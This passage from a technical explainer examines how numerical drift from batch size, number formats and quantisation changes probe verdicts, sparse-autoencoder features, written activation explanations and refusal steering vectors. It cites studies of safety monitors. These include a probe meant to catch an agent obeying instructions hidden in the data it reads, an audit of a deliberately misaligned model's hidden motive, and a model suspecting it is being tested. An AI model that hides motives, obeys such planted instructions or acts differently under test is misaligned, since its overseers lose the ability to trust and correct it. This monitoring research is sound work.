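| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the 20th token, about a fifth of the pairs had diverged, and they produced 96% of the flips.

Most of the rise in the "diverged" column comes from how Khatri grouped the texts, rather than from diverged texts becoming more likely to flip. The column includes every text on which the two runs disagreed at any recorded position, even if they disagreed only after the token that the probe read. By the fifth token, only 33% of these texts had diverged. If the other 67% flipped at the ordinary rate of 0.12%, those that had diverged must have flipped about 11% of the time, close to the 12.9% at the 20th token.

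How often the text splits depends heavily on the number format:

| What changed | First generated token differs | 20th token differs | Verdicts that flip at the prompt | Verdicts that flip at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.36% | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
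| fp32 to bf16 | 2.6% | 32% | 0.12% | 4.4% |
| bf16 to fp16 | 2.9% | 30% | 0.10% | 4.1% |

Once the texts had diverged, the kind of change hardly affected how often verdicts flipped. At the 20th token, between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts on diverged texts flipped in every row where any text diverged. The probes were about as accurate on diverged texts as on texts that did not diverge, with an average gap of at most 0.58 points. A flip on diverged text is therefore best understood as two verdicts on two different texts, and it is weak evidence about whether the stored activations are sound.

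Even when the tokens matched, the flip rate was about twice the rate at the prompt. Some of these pairs had probably diverged between the recorded positions and come back together. The probes' accuracy on matching texts also fell, from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th token, which suggests that more of the scores lay near the boundary.

Numerical drift changes the model's next token much more often than it changes a probe's classification. Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 2.1% of the tokens but only 0.14% of the classifications, even though both depend on the same activations at the last prompt token. A probe's two classes are usually well separated, but the top two of the model's more than 100,000 possible tokens often have nearly equal scores, so small numerical differences can change which one ranks first.

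### Why accuracy hides most flips

The change in accuracy shows only the net effect of the changed predictions. If 14 out of 1,000 predictions change from right to wrong and 11 change from wrong to right, 2.5% of the probe's predictions have changed, but its accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 percentage points.

Flips tend to cancel because a probe is right about half the time on examples at its boundary, so a small shift corrects about as many predictions as it spoils. The net change in the number of correct predictions then behaves like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. With F flips, it is typically about 0.8 × √F, or 4 for 25 flips. A single flip always changes the accuracy, but as the number of flips grows, a larger fraction of them cancel and don't show up in the accuracy.

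Khatri's figures follow this pattern. The test sets averaged 935 texts, so a typical comparison had fewer than one flip at the prompt and about 26 at the 20th token. At the prompt, the flip rate was twice the change in accuracy, and at the 20th token it was nine times the change. A larger test set widens this gap, because the flip rate stays the same while the average change in accuracy shrinks.

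The same cancellation is well known from research on compressed models, which store their weights in fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change under compression, and found that 5% or more of answers could change while accuracy changed by 2% or less. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared 1,707 pairs of results from public evaluations and found that the typical share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 pairs with identical accuracy, the compressed model got different items right.

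With more than two options, accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a compressed 4-bit version of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model built to pick one option from a fixed list. It got six fewer questions right than the original out of 31,275, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and roughly 135 from one wrong option to another. These counts show how accuracy hides flips, but they can't be used to predict how many flips drift will cause, because compression changes a model far more than rounding does.

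A check on stored activations should freeze the probe, run it on both the stored and fresh activations, and count the flips in each direction. In Khatri's data, 6,671 verdicts at the 20th token changed from the first class to the second, and 6,813 changed the other way. A strong imbalance would suggest a shift in the scores, which random rounding does not produce. The check should also examine the margins of the flipped examples, because rounding is unlikely to flip an example that was far from the decision boundary. If such an example flips, the two runs may have read different tokens.

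Finding no flips in a small sample is weak evidence that flips are rare. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that zero flips in 2,400 decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%. For 200 examples, the same method gives an upper limit of 1.8%, more than twenty times the rate that Khatri measured at the prompt.

### Harder tasks, larger batches and stricter thresholds

Khatri's two tasks are fairly easy. At the prompt, the probes correctly classified 98 to 99% of the text messages and 85 to 87% of the reviews, and accuracy on generated text changed almost twice as much for the reviews as for the messages. Khan and Tiwari show that difficulty can matter a lot. Switching Laya from fp32 to bf16 changed 0.2% of its decisions on the kinds of question it had trained on, but 2.2% on unfamiliar questions from public benchmarks. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a small margin (less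 than 1 between the log-probabilities of the top two options), compared with 59% of the unfamiliar ones.

Safety probes may be among the harder cases. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful content. The probes reached an F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on the other two. A probe that makes more mistakes probably has more examples near its boundary, so the 0.076% from Khatri's later study may be too low for such a probe.

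The batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 are also small for a busy server, and larger batches may run on different kernels. In tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, going from batch size 1 to 8 in bf16 flipped 0.33% of 2,400 decisions in a 9-billion-parameter version of Clef and 0.62% in the larger version. Running the models in a different program flipped 0.25% to 0.67% of decisions. They also cite a study of Qwen3.5 in which raising the number of simultaneous users from 1 to 64 changed up to 3.2% of answers. These models and tasks differ from Khatri's in many ways, so batch size may not be the main reason for the higher rates.

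Khatri trained each probe only once, so there is no baseline for judging whether 0.47 points is a lot. Retraining on the same activations with a different random seed would also change some verdicts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found such high variance between seeds, especially for non-linear probes, that they trained many and kept the best. If retraining flips more verdicts than recomputing the activations does, the drift hardly matters for a claim about what probes of this kind can detect. It can still matter to someone who relies on one particular probe, because drift could make that probe wrongly block a user's request.

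A probe that monitors millions of harmless requests needs a threshold that rarely produces false alarms. Khatri tested false-alarm rates as low as 1% and found that the share of positive cases the probes caught changed by at most 0.34 points. AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, changed by at most 0.05 points.

A probe can rank cases well and still perform badly at the threshold used to raise alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Rounding was not the cause, but because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, a drift check should measure margins and flips at the threshold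 in use.

Very low false-alarm rates also require many examples. By Gao's formula, the number of independent harmless examples needed to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below α, with 95% confidence, is at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Khatri's test sets contain 1,066 and 804 examples, including positives, so they are too small to set a threshold for a 0.1% rate, let alone to measure how often rounding moves a score across that threshold.

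## Checking features and written explanations

A linear probe has one decision boundary, while a sparse autoencoder has thousands, one for each direction in its dictionary. A language model that describes an activation in words selects hundreds of tokens in sequence. Drift that almost never changes a probe's classification can therefore change whether at least one feature is active on many tokens, and it can change the wording of an explanation nearly every time. Most of these changes don't affect the finding, so the check has to identify the few that do.

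### A feature close to its cut-off

A feature is one direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, and its value measures how strongly that direction is present in an activation. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the activation by a list of weights and adds a constant, as a probe does. It then sets most of the resulting scores to zero. The simplest designs keep every positive score. Others learn a separate threshold for each feature, or keep only the k highest scores (a top-k cut).

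When a feature has a learned threshold above zero, a tiny change that moves its score across the threshold makes its value jump by about the size of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.00, and the score is 2.01 in the stored run and 1.99 in the fresh one. The score changes by 1%, but the feature's value falls from 2.01 to 0. In a design that keeps every positive score, the same shift would take a value from 0.01 to 0, which hardly matters unless someone is counting active features.

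If the feature's weights have length 1, such a flip is as likely as it was for the probe in the previous section. A 1% error in an activation of length 100 adds noise of about 0.016 to the score, so a feature 0.01 above its threshold switches off 26% of the time, and one 0.1 above it practically never does.

Any single feature rarely flips, but the dictionary is large. Suppose that on a typical token 10 of 16,384 features have scores within 0.1 of their thresholds. That is a density of 10/0.2 = 50 features per unit of score, so the expected number of flips per token is

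0.8 × 0.016 × 50 ≈ 0.6.

If flips are independent, nearly half of all tokens have at least one, so the two runs would not activate exactly the same features on those tokens. A given feature would still almost always match between runs, because it flips on only about one token in 26,000. The 10 is an assumption, but anyone with the stored file and the autoencoder can count the real number.

With a top-k cut, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. Suppose k is 4 and the five highest scores are 9.1, 7.4, 5.2, 3.012 and 3.008. If the last two scores each have independent noise of 0.016, the gap between them has noise of 0.022, and they trade places about 43% of the time. When they do, one feature goes from 3.0 to 0 and the other from 0 to 3.0. A feature can switch off when its own score has not changed, because another feature's score has risen. If the two features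 are near-duplicates, the swap barely affects what an analyst would say about the text.

A variant called BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch during training and normally uses a fixed threshold afterwards. If it is left in training mode, the features kept for one text also depend on the other texts in the batch, which would change the results even in exact arithmetic.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found flips of this kind in a toy model that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. Differences in the last digits between computing environments moved one unit across a top-k cutoff and one match between a known and a learned feature across the study's threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90. Bal now guarantees byte-identical results only within one fixed environment. Across environments, results may differ by a relative 0.0001,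 and any count that depends on a cutoff may differ by one. The workload includes training, so the flips don't measure what happens when a trained autoencoder encodes an activation again, but the tolerance of one is a sensible way to report such counts.

Cluster labels also change at near-ties. Suppose a text lies 40.0 from the nearest cluster centre and 40.1 from the next. An error of length 1 can change each distance by at most 1, so only a gap above 2 guarantees that the label stays the same. Smaller gaps are often safe too, because a random error in thousands of dimensions usually changes either distance by far less than 1. Khatri expects monitors based on neighbours or clusters to be more vulnerable to drift than probes, because of the neighbour overlaps reported earlier. The comparison should keep the cluster centres from the stored run, since reclustering the fresh activations may produce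 different centres, or the same ones under different numbers.

### Feature damage under quantisation

There seems to be no published test of how often ordinary rounding drift changes a language model's features. The closest evidence is about quantisation, which rounds the model's weights to fewer bits and disturbs the model more than changing the batch size does.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in fp16 and again with weights rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. For each model, Duan applied the same frozen autoencoder to both versions on identical tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. For each feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan computed the correlation between its values in the two versions and counted the feature as having "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9. The last column shows perplexity,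 which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia | Features surviving, Gemma | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted the test text better than before, yet almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that features have stayed the same. Most of the features below the threshold were degraded rather than lost. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5.

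The mildest row, 8-bit rounding, is the most relevant to drift. Even this changed the weights by about 1.2% on average, and at least 98% of features survived. Rounding drift doesn't change the weights, so it would be surprising if it did more harm to features as a whole. But survival describes a feature's pattern over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A feature with a correlation of 0.99 can still switch on or off at a particular token, so the result supports claims about what a feature generally responds to much better than claims that it fired at a given token. The survival rate also depends heavily on the 0.9 threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a threshold of 0.80 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

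Duan also compared the fp16 model with itself on the same tokens, and every feature survived with a mean correlation of 1.0000. Identical calls usually give identical bits, so this mainly confirms that the measuring software adds no differences. Repeating the comparison with a different batch size in the second run would provide the missing drift measurement with little extra work.

Strong features survived much more often than weak ones. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest value on any token. With weights rounded to 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia the figures were 96% and 13%. After accounting for strength, rare features were no more fragile than common ones. Pruning, which deletes small weights instead of rounding them, damaged largely the same features. Since both changes mainly damaged weak features, drift would probably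 affect those first too, so a quick check on stored activations can start with them.

The autoencoder has to stay frozen throughout such a comparison. Duan cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Retraining the autoencoder on the fresh activations would therefore mix the effect of drift with the effect of retraining, which is probably much larger.

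Averages over ordinary tokens can also miss damage to unusual ones. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained autoencoders with parts of the training arithmetic in low precision. Storing the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits made no detectable difference on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But on the first token of each sequence, which training had left out and where Gemma's activations are about 14 times their usual length, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of a full-precision autoencoder. Although the experiment tested autoencoder training rather than drift between two runs, it is a good reason to report feature changes at sequence starts separately.

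### An image model recomputed from saved attention

The other close case is *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces how features in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] influence one another. The method runs the model once, saves the attention weights and other intermediate results, and recomputes the output from them. The two outputs would match in exact arithmetic but differ in bf16, because the model's original attention kernel adds numbers in a different order from the explicit recomputation.

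The model turns noise into an image in four steps. Mazur and colleagues recomputed one step at a time for 512 prompts and used the original model for the other steps. They then compared the final latents, the compressed representations that a decoder turns into images.

| Step recomputed | Mean cosine similarity | Approximate relative error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9854 | 17% |
| Second | 0.9982 | 6% |
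| Third | 0.9997 | 2.4% |
| Fourth | 1.0000 | 1% |

The relative errors are calculated from the cosines using the formula given earlier, except for the last one. Its cosine rounds to 1, so that error is calculated from the reported squared errors instead. Recomputing from an earlier step leaves more subsequent steps, each of which can amplify the difference.

Mazur and colleagues describe the resulting images as effectively indistinguishable from the originals. They show images from ten prompts as evidence but did not include them in the study's blind ratings. A rougher replacement of the model, with an average cosine of 0.78, kept the overall composition but visibly changed textures and small objects, so people can see a large enough error in the images.

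A 17% error in a language model's stored activations would point to a fault, as the worked case in an earlier section showed, but in these latents it apparently changed nothing a viewer would notice. The same error can therefore mean very different things depending on what uses the vector. But the comparison covers only pictures, so it doesn't show whether the features inside the model stayed the same.

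### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary text instead of with a dictionary of features. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone.

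In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning.

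The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The imitation stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Rounding drift is tiny compared with the error in reconstructing an activation from its written explanation. The method scales every activation to length 1, which removes any drift that changes only the length. If two randomly chosen activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, the average squared distance from the mean is also 0.5. A score of 0.7 would leave 30% of that unexplained, or 0.15. A drift of 1% has a squared length of 0.0001, which is 1,500 times smaller. An explanation this coarse cannot capture differences that small. However,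 the verbaliser is a large neural network, and a small change in its input can still change which word it chooses.

The written explanations can be useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

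### False claims

Explanations often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and compare each with the text. For their Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details. The false claims were usually still related to the topic. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic advises users to read explanations for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods.

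Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard method adds more unsupported details as training continues, even as the explanations get better at predicting what the model will do. Chen tested Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, and differences between models or graders may explain the disagreement. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser to narrow down the range of activations that fit a description rather than aim at a single one, which slows the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report extensions that reduce false claims. In their tests, every measure improved early in training, but long training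 could hurt some kinds of auditing. Because training changes the explanations, a stored activation and its fresh counterpart should go through the same version of the verbaliser.

A high reconstruction score does not show that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

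Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B support the argument. An autoencoder whose imitation stage used deliberately false summaries from Claude finished with a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest summaries. A Claude grader gave the first autoencoder's claims an average truth score of 0.7%, and the second's 7.6%. Training did remove irrelevant material, such as a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, within 100 steps. On Gemma 3 12B, deleting the closing passage about the current token hurt reconstruction far more than deleting everything before it. The reconstruction score could therefore stay high even if the claims about theme or intention changed completely.

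*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) includes a chance baseline, the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. Even with this baseline, cosine similarity is a poor guide to drift, because the stored and fresh vectors are so similar that a reconstruction will be almost equally close to both.

### Two descriptions of the same vector

The verbaliser samples its words, so two descriptions of exactly the same vector usually differ. There seems to be no published figure for how much they differ. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allowed for this variation by averaging over five explanations of a single token and repeating the procedure ten times with new explanations.

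Suppose the verbaliser's next word is "poem" with probability 60% and "rhyme" with probability 40%. Two independent samples from the same vector disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If drift changes the probabilities for the fresh vector to 59.5% and 40.5%, a sample from the stored vector and one from the fresh vector disagree 48.1% of the time. Someone who generated one explanation from each vector would probably see different words and might blame the drift, although it raised the disagreement rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

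Giving both runs the same random seed makes their explanations less likely to diverge but doesn't prevent it. The two choices then differ only when the random draw falls between 59.5% and 60%, which happens 0.5% of the time. If every token in a 300-token explanation carried that risk, the texts would diverge in 78% of cases. Always taking the most probable token can also produce different texts when two tokens are nearly tied, and it gives only one explanation per vector, so there is no way to see how much the wording varies without drift.

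### A test of meaning

A fair test compares the disagreement between the two vectors with the disagreement within each. It needs several explanations of both:

1. Choose a sample of tokens, including some with unusually large drift.
2. Generate ten explanations from each stored activation and ten from its fresh counterpart, with the same settings and independent random seeds.
3. Remove the labels, shuffle the explanations and have a judge list the claims in each one, separating themes from names and other details.
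4. Have the judge compare explanations in pairs, still without knowing their origin. The disagreement of a pair is the share of claims in either text that have no match in the other or contradict it.
5. Average over pairs from the stored activation, over pairs from the fresh one, and over mixed pairs.

Ten explanations of each vector give 45 stored pairs, 45 fresh pairs and 100 mixed pairs. The quantity of interest is

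excess = mixed disagreement − (stored disagreement + fresh disagreement) / 2

If drift has no effect, the excess should be near zero however much the wording varies. Suppose explanations of the stored vector disagree with each other on 40% of claims, explanations of the fresh vector disagree on 42%, and mixed pairs disagree on 41%. The excess is then 0, because 41% is the average of the first two figures. If mixed pairs disagreed on 60% instead, the excess would be 19 percentage points, and the meaning would clearly have changed.

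Chance can also produce a small excess. To test for this, we can repeatedly divide the same twenty explanations at random into two groups of ten and count how often the excess is at least as large as the observed one. This doesn't work with very few explanations. With three from each vector, there are only ten distinct splits, so the p-value for a single token can't be lower than 0.1. Four from each give 35 splits, which is enough for the usual 5% level. Finding no excess doesn't show that the effect is negligible. That requires a limit set in advance, as a later section explains.

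Two controls show whether the test works. Comparing ten explanations of a stored vector with ten more of the same vector should give an excess near zero. Comparing a stored vector with one from a different token, or from a 4-bit version of the model, should give a clear excess. If the second control doesn't, the judge is missing real differences, and a null result for drift is only weak evidence that drift leaves the explanations unchanged. Compute limits the sample size, because twenty explanations of up to 500 tokens each can take 10,000 tokens per activation tested.

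A language model can act as the judge, but people should check its judgments on the question at hand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated grader to find explanations in which the model seemed to suspect a test. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. In a study by Mazur and colleagues, human annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced an image judged that one intervention had removed a baseball bat's identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of images. A vision-language model given the same instructions judged this in only 37.5%, although on most of the other questions it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

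### Why text embeddings are not enough

A quicker test turns each explanation into a vector with a text-embedding model and computes the cosine similarity between the vectors. This mostly measures whether two texts share a topic and a style. Explanations of the same activation tend to share both, so they may score high even when their claims differ.

Changing a single word in an explanation can change the finding. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the explanations of one token to mention a penalty instead of a reward. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. Odd answers became much more common.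 An embedding model could easily rate the two versions of the text as nearly identical.

A change in wording can also be mistaken for a change in content. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French caused only small drops in the reconstruction score, so most of the content survived. Embedding similarity can still serve as a first screen if it is compared between and within vectors, as the judged claims are, but the final judgment should rest on a claim-by-claim reading.

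For a specific finding, counting one claim is often simpler. If the finding is that the model suspects it is being tested, the judge can mark whether each explanation mentions this. Eight mentions in ten explanations for the stored vector and seven in ten for the fresh one would be no evidence of a change. The rule that turns such counts into a verdict should also be checked, because it can magnify small differences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's explanation mentioned a test. If 1% of explanations contain a stray mention, this rule flags 39% of transcripts. At 1.2%, it flags 45%. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

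Numerical differences can also remove the behaviour that an explanation was meant to account for. In the reward experiment, whether Claude Opus 4.6 answered with even or odd numbers depended on small details of the prompt and on the numerics of the forward pass, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. In such a case, an explanation of the stored activation may be stable even though a fresh run produces an odd number and no longer shows the behaviour.

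## Checking steering directions and patched activations

Some experiments change a model's activations instead of only reading them. A researcher may add a vector to steer the model's behaviour, or replace an activation with one from another text to find out what the original contributes. If the added vector or replacement activation comes from a stored file and the model is run afresh, numerical drift could account for part of the measured effect.

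### A direction from two averages

The usual recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researcher averages the activations of each set at one layer and subtracts one average from the other. The result, r, is a difference-in-means direction. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. In the notation of *AutoLexSteer* (2026), slightly simplified:

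r = average of h(x) over the first set − average of h(x) over the second set

steered activation = h(x) + α × r

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and α sets the steering strength. Steering with the harmful-minus-harmless direction can make a chat model refuse harmless requests.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each activation has length 100, rounding moves it by 1 in a random direction, and the two averages lie 20 apart. With one prompt per set, the two errors combine to √2, or 7% of r's length. With n prompts per set, independent errors partly cancel, and the error in r shrinks to √(2/n). With 256 prompts per set, the error is 0.09, or 0.4% of r's length, and the cosine between the stored and fresh directions is 0.99999.

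Averaging doesn't shrink an error that is the same for every prompt. If a changed setting adds the same vector of length 1 to every harmful prompt's activation, the harmful average is off by 1 however many prompts there are. This offset lowers the cosine to 0.9988 if it is at right angles to r, but if it is parallel to r, the cosine stays at 1 and the length changes by 5%.

When a steering direction is the difference between the average activations of two prompt sets, an offset that affects both sets equally cancels out. An offset can remain if one average comes from a stored file and the other from a fresh run, or if the two sets are processed differently, for example with different padding. A simple test is to average fresh minus stored activations over all the prompts in a set. If the errors are random and each has length 1, their average over 256 prompts should have a length of about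 1/16, or 0.06. A length of 0.5 would reveal an offset.

### How closely two estimates can agree

Even with exact arithmetic, a different choice of prompts gives a slightly different direction. Varshney calculates how much two such estimates should agree, assuming that the activations in each set scatter around their true average with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and that the two true averages lie δ apart. The two estimates come from splitting the n prompts in each set into halves and computing a direction from each half.

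1. Each average now uses n/2 prompts, so its expected squared error is 2σ²/n per coordinate.
2. Subtracting two averages adds their squared errors, which gives 4σ²/n per coordinate and 4dσ²/n in total.
3. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product of the two directions, a · b, is δ² on average.
4. The errors do add to each direction's squared length, which averages δ² + 4dσ²/n.

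Dividing the product by the squared length gives the expected cosine, δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n). With ρ = δ/σ for the separation of the sets and κ = nρ²/d, this becomes

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ).

Varshney calls this value the noise floor. Sampling alone would produce a cosine at this floor, so such a cosine is not evidence that anything else has changed.

Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 coordinates per activation, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. At layer 16, ρ was 61.33, so κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627 and the floor is 1 / (1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994. Two directions from the same model and dataset therefore differ by about 11% of their length. Across six layers, the formula came within 0.0008 of the floor measured by splitting the data.

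Calculating the floor requires measuring ρ. Assuming ρ = 1 would have given a floor of 0.04. The measured ρ also needs correcting, because sampling errors lengthen the estimated direction. In simulations with d = 2,048 coordinates and n = 256 prompts per set, the uncorrected estimate of ρ was 4.03 when the true value was 0.5, and 5.00 when it was 3. Subtracting 2dσ²/n from the squared length before taking the square root removes most of this bias.

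The 4 in the formula applies when comparing directions from two halves of a sample of n prompts. Directions from two separate samples of n prompts each would have a cosine of about 1 / (1 + 2/κ), or 0.997 in this example, so a cosine should be compared with a floor for the same sample size.

Varshney applies the formula to a cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili published for the refusal directions of an original and a compressed Llama-2-7B. Chhabra and Khalili did not give the number of prompts. The floor depends on that number and on how ρ carries over to a larger model, and could be anywhere from 0.958 (100 prompts) to 0.998 (1,024 prompts). The published cosine could therefore be well above the floor or slightly below it.

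### When both directions come from the same prompts

Varshney then tested whether compression rotates the refusal direction. The test used 89 prompts per set and compared the original Qwen model with copies whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 4 bits.

| Bits per weight | Relative error of the weights | Cosine with the original direction | Floor within the compressed model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
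| 8 | 0.6% | 0.9999 | 0.983 | Within noise |
| 4 | 10.7% | 0.9647 | 0.980 | Rotated |

Varshney measured each floor inside the compressed model because compression can make activations noisier, which lowers the agreement between estimates without rotating the true direction. A direction counts as rotated if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the floor, where the standard deviation is the floor's over 200 random splits. For 4 bits, that limit is 0.9803 − 2 × 0.0052 = 0.9699.

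The floor is too lenient for this comparison because the halves used for it share no prompts, whereas both directions came from the same 89 prompts. Any peculiarity of those prompts affects both directions alike and hardly lowers their cosine. A cosine of 0.971 in the 4-bit model would have passed as noise even if the direction had really turned. For this reason, Varshney describes the 8-bit result as no detected movement, which is a weaker claim than that the direction did not change. A benchmark of exactly 1 would be too strict, however, because compression errors vary from prompt to prompt and add some noise to the compressed model's estimate alone.

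Quantisation, unlike rounding drift, changes the weights, so the table provides an upper reference point for drift and a method for checking it. Stored and fresh directions normally come from identical texts, so the right benchmark for detecting a fault is how much the direction varies between acceptable fresh runs.

The split-half floor still helps in judging whether rounding matters. In the example above, rounding changed a direction by 0.4%, while a new choice of prompts changed Varshney's direction by about 11%. If a claim about a direction still holds with a new choice of prompts, a 0.4% change from rounding is very unlikely to overturn it.

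Sampling noise can be larger still. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat from random subsets of 500 prompt pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine with the vector from all 500 pairs passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the vectors differ by about a third of their length, and these cosines are biased upward because the full set includes each subset.

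Braun also found that different prompt formats produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. A lower cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that a vector will act differently. The direct test is to steer the same model with the stored vector and the fresh one, at the same strength, and compare the results.

The length of the vector also matters. In another of Varshney's experiments, which scaled the added vector to the length of the activation, a strength of 1 raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from near normal to near the maximum. At a strength of 4, the model refused none of them, possibly because its output had degenerated. Varshney withheld the exact rates because no one had checked the automatic refusal counter against human judgement, but errors in the counter are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A stored vector that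 is several times too long, perhaps because of a normalisation mistake, could therefore ruin an experiment even if its cosine similarity with the correct vector is exactly 1.

### When every score shifts

A direction r can also serve as a detector that raises an alarm when the score r · h(x) exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and, from stored activations, two harmful prompts score 1 and 3 and two harmless ones score −1 and −3. If every fresh score is 2 higher, the harmful prompts score 3 and 5 and the harmless ones 1 and −1. The ranking is unchanged, so AUROC is still perfect, but one harmless prompt now raises a false alarm.

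Varshney demonstrated the effect on 1,200 artificial examples with 64 coordinates. A large shift left AUROC unchanged at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Refitting only the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

Attenuation is a different fault, in which the signal that separates the classes weakens while the noise from other directions stays the same. It lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy. A threshold can't restore a weakened signal, so the detector needs retraining.

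Plotting fresh scores against stored ones distinguishes a shift from attenuation. A pure shift gives a line with slope 1 that misses the origin, while attenuation gives a slope below 1 with more scatter. In one of Varshney's cases, reducing the signal to 60% of its strength gave a slope of 0.69, so the slope detects attenuation but underestimates its size. Varshney built these faults into artificial data, so the results don't show how often either occurs. The flips in Khatri's probe experiments went almost equally in both directions, so a clear shift between stored and fresh scores points to a mistake rather than to rounding.

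### Putting an activation back in its own place

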